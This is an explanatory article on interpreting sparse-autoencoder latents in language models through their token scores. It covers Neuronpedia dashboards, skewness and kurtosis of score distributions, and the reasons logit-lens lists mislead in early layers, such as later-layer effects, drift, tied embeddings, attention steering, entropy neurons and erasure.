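Most people first see token scores on a dashboard. Neuronpedia is a public website for interpretability research where users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. A typical page shows text that activates the latent, how often the latent is active, a histogram of its token scores, and its ten highest and ten lowest tokens. The site calls these two lists "positive logits" and "negative logits", although they contain scores for a direction rather than the logits of any real text. Many pages also have an automatic label, which a language model such as GPT-4 writes from the top activations, according to the site's guide, *SAE Features*. The label therefore describes only what activates the latent.

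### The highest and lowest tokens

These lists are typical and come from two latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and one in layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Latent | Highest tokens | Some of the lowest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 2995 | closing braces, from 1.15 down to 0.89 | nesday (−0.79), cffff (−0.70), LLP (−0.68) |
| GPT-2 small, 15965 | two-digit numbers, from 0.80 down to 0.73 | aido (−0.75), BIP (−0.67), jah (−0.65) |
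| Gemma 2 9B | Dashboard, with and without a leading space (2.17 and 2.16) | wymien (−0.36), EconPapers (−0.35), wine (−0.32) |

On Neuronpedia, the ten highest-scoring tokens of latent 2995 all contain a closing brace, and those of latent 15965 are all two-digit numbers. The lowest-scoring tokens of both latents are unrelated fragments. The Gemma latent on Neuronpedia follows the same pattern, with a much larger gap between the scores of the top tokens and the rest.

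Bricken and colleagues have a hypothesis for why the lowest tokens so rarely have a theme, which came from comparing two models. They trained a second one-layer model from a different random seed and found a latent in it that closely matched their Arabic-script latent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two latents' activations. The token scores agreed less well, because Arabic tokens scored high in both models but the scores in the large central hump were mostly unrelated. They attribute the hump to "weight interference": the model might do best with all of those scores at zero, but it has more directions than its dimensions can hold without overlap, so the scores scatter around zero.

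With 50,257 tokens, random variation alone produces some fairly extreme scores. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest would typically be about 4.2 standard deviations below the mean and the tenth lowest about 3.5. The ten lowest scores of latent 15965 run from −0.75 to −0.64, and both ends of that range fit a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.18. So we need not suppose that the latent suppresses "aido" in particular.

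The same estimate puts the top token of latent 15965 only 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, barely higher than random scatter alone would produce. Its top list is convincing because of the shared theme, but ten number tokens are weaker evidence than they seem. Similar tokens tend to have similar rows in $W_U$, so a direction that happens to align with one number will raise the scores of the others too. If the scores of the other two latents also scatter normally, the top score is about six standard deviations above the mean for latent 2995 and more than 25 for the Gemma latent.

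Training gives another reason for the difference between the two ends. The usual training loss is $-\log p$ of the token that actually comes next. Its derivative with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$, and its derivative with respect to any other token's logit is that token's probability. If "nesday" has a one-in-a-million chance of following a brace, slightly changing its logit makes almost no difference to the loss, so training does little to correct its score. Raising the logit of the right token reduces the loss a lot when the model gives that token a low probability. Suppressing a token is only useful if the model would otherwise give it a substantial probability.

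Some bottom lists do have a theme. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* says it is generally rare for both ends to be interpretable, but gives latent 2896 as a plausible exception, with male titles and names near the top and words about women at the bottom. Another latent on Neuronpedia has "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" among its highest tokens and "official" and "documentation", in several languages, among its lowest. (The page prints the lowest scores without minus signs, so only the heading shows that they are negative.) The latent's automatic label is "documentation links and related topics", even though it lowers the score of "documentation". This may be because the latent is active just after that word, when a section title is more likely than a repeat.

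A list of the top ten tokens can make a latent's theme look too narrow. Latent 89, for example, favours all-capitals tokens generally, but its list appears to be about two-letter capitals. Automatic measures of how related the top tokens are can speed up reading, but they don't remove this problem.

A token list is also uninformative about a latent if every other latent has the same list. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes this problem for lists that rank tokens by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and a chosen vector. In earlier work by the same author on GPT-3's embeddings, roughly the same hundred tokens, the ones closest to the average embedding, came up whatever the vector was. For latents of Gemma-2B, the paper instead divides each token's cosine distance from the latent by its cosine distance from the average embedding, and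 lists the tokens with the smallest ratios. This worked well for some latents but often needed adjusting by hand.

This problem affects token scores much less. Centring across the vocabulary doesn't change the ranking by score, and a token whose row is close to the average has a centred score close to zero, which puts it near the middle. Anyone adding cosines as a second column should therefore subtract the average row first.

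### Latents 6649 and 4467

Latent 6649, from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, is a typical case. Bloom and Lin describe its histogram as roughly normal with outliers. The highest-scoring tokens suggest a statistics theme, and the lowest are uninterpretable. For a latent like this, the top tokens contain most of the useful information in the scores, and the central hump can be ignored. "Promotes words from statistics" is a reasonable first guess to test later, but it covers only the direct effect, because this SAE reads the residual stream before layer 8 and four layers follow.

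Latent 4467, from the same SAE, is harder. These are its lists on Neuronpedia:

| Highest | Score | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nor" | 1.32 | " Clause" | −0.94 |
| "facebook" | 1.22 | " Coalition" | −0.87 |
| "sorry" | 1.19 | " Labour" | −0.86 |
| "subject" | 1.18 | " Gul" | −0.85 |
| "cause" | 1.18 | " Par" | −0.84 |
| "united" | 1.17 | " Mobil" | −0.83 |
| "reply" | 1.16 | " Polk" | −0.82 |
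| "john" | 1.16 | " Conc" | −0.81 |
| "else" | 1.16 | " Ch" | −0.81 |
| "negative" | 1.15 | " Bill" | −0.81 |

The latent promotes tokens that lack a leading space. None of the highest-scoring tokens starts with a space, and all of the lowest-scoring ones do. When Bloom and Lin split the histogram into tokens with and without a leading space, the two groups separated clearly. Someone looking only at the tokens' meanings could easily misinterpret the latent as being about email, because of "Subject", "reply" and "sorry", or British politics, because of "Clause", "Coalition", "Labour" and "Bill".

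The highest tokens are also all lower case, and the lowest all start with a capital. Twenty tokens can't show how much the leading space and the capital each contribute. To find out, one can compare the average scores of tokens in four groups, split by whether they have a leading space and whether they start with a capital, or look up the four forms of a few common words, such as "the", " the", "The" and " The".

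The latent's two automatic labels, "paragraph separators that come in pairs" and "numerical values or dates within the text", don't mention spaces. The paragraph label could fairly describe the activating text, because a word that follows a blank line has no leading space, but it leaves out the effect on the next token.

In this case the histogram was more informative than the top tokens. But looking at a histogram for each of the 24,576 latents is slow, so it helps to summarise each histogram's shape in a few numbers.

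### Standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis

Let $\bar{s}$ be the mean of a latent's $n$ token scores. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures their spread:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}.$$

Writing $q_t = (s_t - \bar{s})/\sigma$ for the number of standard deviations between a token's score and the mean, the other two statistics are

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t q_t^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t q_t^4.$$

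Cubing keeps the sign, so skewness is positive when the long tail is on the right and negative when it is on the left. The fourth power removes the sign and gives much more weight to scores far from the mean, so kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, regardless of side. A normal distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3.

Suppose an invented vocabulary has ten tokens with scores 5, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −2 and −2. The mean is 0 and the squares add up to 40, so the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

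| Score | Tokens | $q$ | Sum of $q^3$ | Sum of $q^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 15.625 | 39.0625 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| −1 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | | 13.5 | 41.5 |

Dividing the totals by ten gives a skewness of 1.35 and a kurtosis of 4.15. The single token at 5 accounts for 94% of the kurtosis. Reversing the sign of every score would change the skewness to −1.35 and leave the other two statistics unchanged.

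Many programs subtract 3 from the kurtosis and report "excess kurtosis", which is 1.15 for this list. The textbook chapter *Distribution shape measures* also gives a formula with a correction for small samples. On these ten scores it returns 3.0, which is easy to mistake for the kurtosis of a normal distribution. Spreadsheets apply such a correction too, and CUNY's *Other Descriptions of Data* works through it for the KURT function. With a vocabulary of 50,257 the correction is negligible, but it still matters whether the program has subtracted 3.

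In a full vocabulary, the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis differ in how strongly they respond to a few extreme scores. If the scores are normal except for 50 tokens, all ten standard deviations above the mean, those tokens raise the standard deviation by only 5%, which is too little to reveal them. Skewness rises from 0 to about 0.8, and kurtosis from 3 to about 10.7. Kurtosis is therefore the best of the three at finding a latent that strongly promotes a small set of tokens, but it is also the most sensitive to single outliers. In otherwise normal scores, one stray token at 20 standard deviations, such as an unused string with a long row in $W_U$, doubles the kurtosis to about 6, which is a good reason to remove such tokens beforehand.

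A large standard deviation can reveal the opposite kind of latent, which shifts a large share of the vocabulary. Searching for high kurtosis misses these latents, because a score distribution with two wide humps has light tails and its kurtosis can fall below 3. But the standard deviation also depends on the scale of the scores, so it is only comparable across latents normalised in the same way. Skewness and kurtosis don't change when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant.

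Skewness misses a latent whose tails balance. Bloom and Lin point out that they would not have identified latent 2896 as a suppressor of words about women, because its skewness isn't negative. None of the three statistics depends on which token has which score, so shuffling the scores across the vocabulary would destroy any theme but leave all three unchanged. A striking value is therefore only a reason to read the tokens.

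### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

The idea of sorting by shape came from work on individual neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained from different random seeds learn the same neurons. They ran five versions of GPT-2 medium, differing only in seed, on 100 million tokens of text and measured the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the others. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation in each of the other models and averaged these values. They then subtracted a baseline, the best correlation obtainable after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, to account for the match expected if individual neurons had no special role.

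They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The rate was similar in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%.

To see what the neurons do to the output, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each one's output weights by $W_U$, the same calculation as for a latent's token scores. They found three recurring shapes:

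- **Prediction neurons** raise a coherent set of tokens and leave most others about where they were. One example raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. These neurons have high kurtosis and positive skewness.
- **Suppression neurons** lower such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. They have high kurtosis and negative skewness.
- **Partition neurons** divide the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. They have high variance.

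Almost all the universal neurons in later layers belonged to one of these types. The researchers also computed the statistics for every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium models, this time from the cosines between output weights and token rows. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but at the very end suppression neurons suddenly became the more common type. GPT-2's tied embeddings might have produced this pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results.

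The suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so a neuron that suppresses years tends to be active right before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate. Someone who saw only the activating text would conclude that the neuron predicts years. The latent that suppresses "documentation" in text about documentation may be a similar case.

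An unusually small standard deviation can also be informative. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model but the lowest variance of token scores. Fixing its activation at higher values made the model's predictions less certain but barely changed the order of the tokens. It was an entropy neuron, which works through the final normalisation, and a list of its top tokens would not have helped identify it.

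*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study, supports the importance of universal neurons in general, though not of these three types in particular. The study set neurons' outputs to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions. Removing universal neurons had a clear effect, while removing other neurons had very little. Universal neurons in early layers appeared particularly critical, whereas prediction and suppression neurons are concentrated in late layers, so a neuron can evidently matter a great deal without having a recognisable score distribution.

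### Four types of latent

Bloom and Lin computed the same three statistics for SAE latents in GPT-2 small. They plotted skewness against the logarithm of kurtosis, coloured each point by standard deviation, and inspected latents from different regions of the plot. They describe four types:

| Type | Statistics | What the latents seem to do |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Promote specific tokens or small sets, such as closing brackets and quotation marks |
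| Partition | Higher standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Separate tokens by leading space or capital letter; the clearest cases have two humps |
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07 | Promote a recognisable set, such as digits, all-capitals tokens or one form of verb |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Probably suppress a set of tokens |

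These describe regions in a scatterplot, and using them as a classifier would be a mistake. Apart from the range for prediction latents, the table has no numbers because Bloom and Lin set no exact thresholds. They also didn't count what proportion of latents belongs to each type. They published plots for every layer but analysed mainly layer 8, in a single model.

The one numerical range, a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07, is hard to apply to other sets of scores. Latent 15965, which promotes two-digit numbers, looks like a prediction latent, but its scores on Neuronpedia imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.18, most likely because the two sets of scores were scaled differently. Percentiles within a layer avoid this problem, and Gurnee and colleagues used them to compare neurons across layers and models.

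The word "suppression" also means different things in the two studies. A suppression neuron has high kurtosis because it greatly lowers the scores of a small set of tokens, whereas a suppression latent's distribution skews left but has low kurtosis, so it lacks extreme outliers. Bloom and Lin doubt that a clear boundary separates these latents from partition latents. They suggest that suppression latents might be partition latents that are active in narrower contexts and suppress a more specific set of tokens.

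Part of the overlap follows from the vocabulary itself. By Bloom and Lin's count, 33,135 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens (66%) start with a space. If a latent raises the tokens that don't start with a space, the scores might form two normal humps with equal standard deviations and centres three standard deviations apart. The smaller hump is then on the right, and the distribution has a skewness of 0.37 and a kurtosis of 2.3, which matches the description of a partition latent. If the latent instead raises the tokens that do start with a space, the kurtosis is still 2.3, but the smaller hump is on the left and the skewness is −0.37. By the table, this is a suppression latent, even though it divides the vocabulary in the same place.

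Softmax further blurs the distinction between promoting and suppressing because it ignores a constant added to every logit. Raising the logits of all tokens without a leading space by 1 therefore has the same effect as lowering the logits of all other tokens by 1. When a latent moves the logits of 50 tokens, the other 50,000 provide a natural zero point, so we can say that the latent promotes or suppresses those 50. When it separates a third of the vocabulary from the rest, there is no such zero point, and a label like "favours tokens without a leading space over tokens with one" is more accurate than "promotes" or "suppresses".

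## Why the scores mislead in early and middle layers

The formula $W_U d_i$ gives a ranked list of tokens for a latent in any layer, but how interpretable the list is depends strongly on the layer's depth. Liu and Deng measured this across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. There were too many lists to read by hand, so they used a rule that needs only the weights.

### How often the top tokens cohere

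Liu and Deng tried 23 measures of coherence and kept three that were only moderately correlated with one another:

- Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the top ten tokens. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A pair's similarity is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the longer string, and the measure averages over all pairs.
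- Cosine similarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of the top ten tokens.
- Top-100 entropy, taken over the softmax of the hundred highest scores, is low when a few tokens score far above the rest and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all hundred scores are equal.

A latent counts as coherent if both similarities are above their cutoffs and the entropy is below its cutoff. The measures vary smoothly across latents, so there is no natural place to put the cutoffs. Liu and Deng therefore set each cutoff to the measure's median in one calibration layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and used the same three cutoffs in every other layer.

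Averaged over layers, 24.0% of latents pass in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. These rates depend heavily on the cutoffs, so they don't measure the share of latents that are interpretable. Half of the latents in the calibration layer pass each test by construction, so the joint rate there would be 12.5% if the tests were independent and cannot exceed 50%. When Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, the average fell from about 50% to 10% in both Gemma models and from 33% to 7% in Llama. The rates also aren't comparable between model families, because the entropy cutoff is 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.91 for Llama, which lets much flatter lists pass in Llama.

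The pattern across layers is far more stable. The rank correlation between the new layer-by-layer pass rates and the original ones stayed above 0.95 throughout that range of cutoffs. In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the final layer.

Liu and Deng also checked their rule against a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which read the top five tokens of each sampled latent and decided whether they expressed one coherent meaning. Agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the sample contained only latents that passed all three tests or failed all three, and agreement would probably be lower with borderline cases included. For Llama's decoder directions, the sample also started at layer 16, so it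 doesn't test the near-zero rates in early layers.

The spelling test is also biased against themes whose words are spelled differently. "run" and "runs" have a similarity of 0.75, while "tea" and "coffee" have 0.17, which is below the cutoff of 0.19 for Gemma 2 9B. A latent that promotes the names of drinks could therefore fail the test, even though a person would see the theme at once.

A token list can have a clear theme and still be wrong about the output. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of these lists in Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. They set latents to several fixed activations on 100 neutral prefixes, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. They counted how many of these were also among the 25 tokens with the latent's highest scores.

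| Layer of the latent | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% |
| 13 | 3.8% |
| 17 | 15.4% |
| 22 | 18.3% |

The vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so random lists would overlap by about 0.01%. The 1% overlap at layer 7 is higher than that, so the scores there contain some information, but it amounts to only one correct token for every four latents. Even at layer 22, the list omits more than four fifths of the tokens that rise most.

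### What later layers add

The main cause follows from the algebra. Normalisation aside, an attention or MLP block turns its input $x$ into $x + R(x)$. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by $\delta + J\delta = (I + J)\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $R$ at that input. The next block receives this changed vector and applies its own factor. If one more layer follows the latent, with Jacobians $J_A$ for attention and $J_M$ for the MLP, then a small increase in the latent's activation changes the final state in the direction

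$$(I + J_M)(I + J_A)\,d_i = d_i + J_A d_i + J_M d_i + J_M J_A d_i.$$

Each term on the right is one route from the latent to the output. The term $d_i$ goes straight through the residual stream, $J_A d_i$ is the attention block's response to the latent, and $J_M d_i$ is the MLP's. The last term is the MLP's response to the attention block's response. The logit lens keeps $d_i$ and drops the other three.

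Suppose a toy model has two dimensions and three tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are (2, 0) for " cat", (1.6, 0.4) for " cats" and (0, 2) for " sat". The latent's decoder direction is (1, 0). The attention block responds to (1, 0) by adding (0, 0.5). The MLP responds to (1, 0) by adding (−1, 1), and to any vector along the second dimension by adding a copy of that vector.

| Term | Vector | " cat" | " cats" | " sat" |
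|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_i$ | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| $J_A d_i$ | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $J_M d_i$ | (−1, 1) | −2 | −1.2 | 2 |
| $J_M J_A d_i$ | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |

By its token scores, this latent promotes " cat". Its full effect is to promote " sat", the token with the lowest score.

Every further layer multiplies the number of terms by four, so a latent with four layers after it has 256 terms, and one with twelve has about 16.8 million. The missing terms can change which tokens score highest, though a large count doesn't guarantee this, because the terms could be tiny or cancel out. For latent 4209 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, Lee and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens were fragments and unrelated words such as " resil", "soDeliveryDate" and " Haram". Once they included the responses of later layers, the top tokens were " forestry",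 " deforestation" and " forests".

The Jacobians also depend on the text, since each block's response depends on everything else in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues measured how much the full direction varies from one token of text to another, on a scale where 0 means it never changes and values near 1 mean it changes a lot. In Gemma 3 1B, the variation was 0.20 at layer 22 and 0.89 at layer 7. So no single list of tokens can be right for an early latent in every context.

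Some latents in middle layers may have no fixed theme. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, in Gemma 2 2B. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. One pair from layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

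To test this, the researchers steered the model towards one latent of a pair and asked another language model which latent's activating text the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided in about 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, compared with 71% when they came from other passages. Sun and colleagues suggest that such latents track whichever topic is current, though they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

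### Drift between layers

Later layers may also change a direction in much the same way in every context. The model then represents the same thing in different directions at different depths, and $W_U$ fits only the final layer's direction. This is called representational drift, and researchers first noticed it in whole residual stream states.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model modeled on GPT-3. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. The researchers also averaged the lens's predictions over a large amount of text and compared them with the model's own average predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler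 divergence. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differs from Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, by only 0.0068 bits.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" looks for the cause in the covariance matrices of the states, which describe the directions in which states vary most. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance in later layers. With those two removed, the covariance still changes gradually from layer to layer, and often sharply at the last.

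Only some of these errors affect latents. Part of the error for whole states may come from a constant vector that is present at every position and that later layers compensate for. This vector adds the same scores to every lens prediction, but a decoder direction doesn't contain it, so it can't distort $W_U d_i$. If the direction that represents a feature changes between layers, $W_U d_i$ is misleading, because $W_U$ scores tokens by what $d_i$ represents in the final layer.

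Some evidence of drift comes from latents themselves. Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by very dense latents, those active on more than 20% of tokens, in different layers of Gemma 2 2B. The subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but the two groups differed from each other, and the last few layers differed from both. The comparison covers only these dense latents, which are a small minority.

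Latents for particular languages make a useful test because an analyst can tell what they detect without looking at token scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million latents of Llama 3.2 1B for ones that are often active in one of 15 languages and much less often in the others. They found 540, mostly in middle and late layers. The deeper the layer, the more these latents' top tokens came from their own language. In shallow layers the top tokens tended to be generic, often English or a mixture of languages.

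An analyst who saw only the token scores would therefore have missed what the shallow latents detect. But the comparison is between different latents, so it can't distinguish drift from the possibility that shallow latents do something else.

### Tied embeddings and input tokens

Drift and the missing terms explain why early lists are often meaningless, as in Llama. They don't explain why Gemma's early lists, on the left side of its U-shape, are coherent. This is probably because Gemma ties its embeddings.

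In a model with tied embeddings, the residual stream at each position starts out as the current token's row of $W_U$ (Gemma also multiplies it by a constant). An early SAE has to reconstruct that row, so a latent that is active on " freezer" tends to have a decoder direction close to the row for " freezer". Multiplying that direction by $W_U$ compares it with every row, so " freezer" gets the highest score, followed by tokens with similar rows. The list is coherent and describes the input correctly, but " freezer" rarely follows " freezer". The toy latent above is an example if its model has tied embeddings, because (1, 0) is then the direction of the embedding of " cat".

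Liu and Deng tested the input side by multiplying each encoder direction by the input embedding matrix, which gives the tokens most likely to activate the latent. In Llama, which has separate input and output matrices, these lists are very often coherent in the first layers and almost never after the first third of the model. The falling curve for input tokens and the rising curve for output tokens cross at about layer 11, where both are below 1%. In Gemma, the input lists follow nearly the same U-shape as the output lists. This fits the explanation well, although Gemma and Llama differ in many other ways and their SAEs come from different projects.

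Tying the input and output embeddings does not bring early layers closer to the output space. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B by fitting a linear map between their embedding matrices, then averaging the cosine between the two vectors for each token. The average cosine was 0.72 between the tied matrix and the untied model's output matrix, but only 0.53 between the tied matrix and the untied model's input matrix. The shared matrix becomes mainly an output matrix because updates from the output side are much larger early in training.

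The early layers then have to start from vectors suited to a different purpose. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens, which fits a linear correction for each layer, and measured how far its predictions were from the model's final ones. At the input layer, the gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The two models learned from different versions of the training data, which might explain some of the difference. Still, a coherent list of top tokens from an early layer of a tied model is no evidence that the layer already works in the output space.

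Models in the same family can differ in whether they tie their embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues point out that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie them, while those with 8 billion or more have separate matrices, so it is worth checking the exact model's configuration file.

An analyst can recognise the problem by comparing the top tokens with the activating text. If the latent is active on those same tokens, and the text seldom continues with them, the list probably describes the latent's input. Such a latent has a high input score and a low output score, in the terms of *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. It still has a direct effect on the output, but that effect may be a small part of what it does. Liu and Deng's ablations changed the logit of the top token even for coherent latents in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B.

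### Latents that steer attention

In the middle of Gemma's U-shape, many latents have no theme from either the input or the output. Some of them may mainly affect which positions later layers read information from. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position, and attends from one position to another when the query of the first matches the key of the second. A latent can change the query at its own position, which changes where the head attends from there. It can also change the key, which changes how strongly later positions attend to that position. Neither effect has to favour any particular token.

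Liu and Deng looked for such latents by multiplying each decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices. For each head, they treated every latent as a query and computed its attention over all latents in the dictionary as keys. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten keys. They call it a key hub if, in at least one head, it receives on average more than 25% of the attention from its ten strongest queries.

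| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Like the coherence rates, these averages over layers depend on the thresholds. A latent also gets one chance to qualify for each head in the layer. The competition between latents is artificial, because only a small fraction of the dictionary is active in real text. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's larger dictionary partly explains its lower rates, since each latent has twice as many competitors.

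Their ablations are better evidence that the effect is real. For each specialist, they took the passage that activates it most strongly, set the specialist's activation to zero and measured the change in the head's attention. For comparison, they did the same to a non-specialist that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. Depending on the layer, the median change was 43 to 2,161 times as large for query specialists as for the matched non-specialists, and 9 to 37 times as large for key hubs. But zeroing a key hub typically changed the average attention from later positions by only about 0.001.

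In both Gemma models, latents with coherent top tokens tended to have lower attention scores than the rest, and attention scores were highest in the middle layers, where coherence was lowest. But the two groups' scores overlap a great deal, so incoherent top tokens are only weak evidence that a latent steers attention. In Llama's early layers the relation reversed, and latents that recognise input tokens could have the higher attention scores.

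The expansion into $I$ and $J$ terms is also limited because it follows the latent at a single position. When later positions attend to a key hub, the effect appears in their predictions and not in the prediction at the hub's own position, so an analyst who looks only at the next token may find no effect.

### Latents that act through the final normalisation

All the causes so far involve layers after the latent, so they should matter less towards the end of the model. But a latent can have misleading scores even in the last layer if it works by changing the length of the residual stream vector, as entropy neurons do.

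To find which directions entropy neurons write to, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues decomposed the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the matrix scales them (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). The matrix scales the last dozen or so by a factor close to zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these last directions, which the researchers call an effective null space.

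The final LayerNorm divides the longer vector by a larger number. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Doubling the divisor halves the logits, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The tokens stay in the same order, but the prediction is less certain.

To test whether a neuron acts through LayerNorm's divisor, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once letting the divisor change as usual and once holding it at its original value. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of the effect disappeared when the divisor stayed fixed. There was no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

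When a passage repeats, GPT-2 small becomes very confident in its predictions for the second copy, and one entropy neuron becomes more active. Preventing the increase in the neuron's activity lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

SAE latents can work in the same way. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lies in the ten least amplified directions of $W_U$. The share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Most of the remaining latents were dense, and they made up 40% of all dense latents in that SAE. Their top tokens were typically strings that the model had hardly seen in training. Removing one of them, latent 14325, changed the entropy of the predictions far more than removing random latents. Holding the RMSNorm divisor fixed reduced this change. Other latents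 in the group had almost no effect on entropy, so knowing that a latent writes into the null space isn't enough to identify what it does.

The weights alone also can't show whether a neuron acts through LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in versions of GPT-2 with LayerNorm removed, the same neurons still had large weights and flat token scores, even though they could no longer act through LayerNorm.

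Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which directly raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. Although this effect is direct, the neurons' top tokens would still be hard to interpret. One such neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, so its highest-scoring tokens would look like a random collection. Only a comparison with token frequencies would reveal the pattern.

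### Erasure

The logit lens also relies on a latent's output remaining in the residual stream until the end. In the toy example, the MLP adds −1 in the first dimension, which removes exactly what the latent wrote. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that models free up space in the residual stream this way, which they called memory management.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a small model with four layers. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ is present in a later state $a$ with the projection ratio,

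$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which is 1 if all of $b$ is still there and 0 if none is. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output. When the researchers hid the first head's output from those heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the later heads were responding to the earlier one.

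Erasure makes a component's direct effect misleading. The researchers wrote prompts whose next token matched the head's output direction, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Direct logit attribution, the counterpart of the logit lens for heads, showed the head favouring " bottom" over " top". When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution hardly changed, although a head that was using the prompt should have stopped favouring " bottom". The same replacement greatly changed the result for four other heads with large apparent contributions.

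The later heads had misleading scores as well. Across a sample of ordinary text, their contributions tended to oppose the first head's, and on average they cancelled about 61% of its apparent effect on the model's top two tokens. Someone who looked only at the later heads might conclude that they suppress particular tokens, when they are removing what an earlier head wrote. The same could be true of a latent whose lowest tokens have a clear theme, so it is worth looking for an earlier latent whose top tokens share that theme.

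This evidence comes from one head in one small model, and nobody has counted how often later layers erase the output of SAE latents. An analyst can easily adapt the check to latents by computing the projection ratio with $f_i d_i$ in place of the head's output and the residual stream of each later layer in place of $a$. Other latents may overlap with $d_i$, so it is best to run the model with and without the latent and use the difference between the two residual streams.

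### Matching symptoms to causes

A symptom can have several causes, and a latent can have more than one problem, so the middle column lists only the cause to suspect first.

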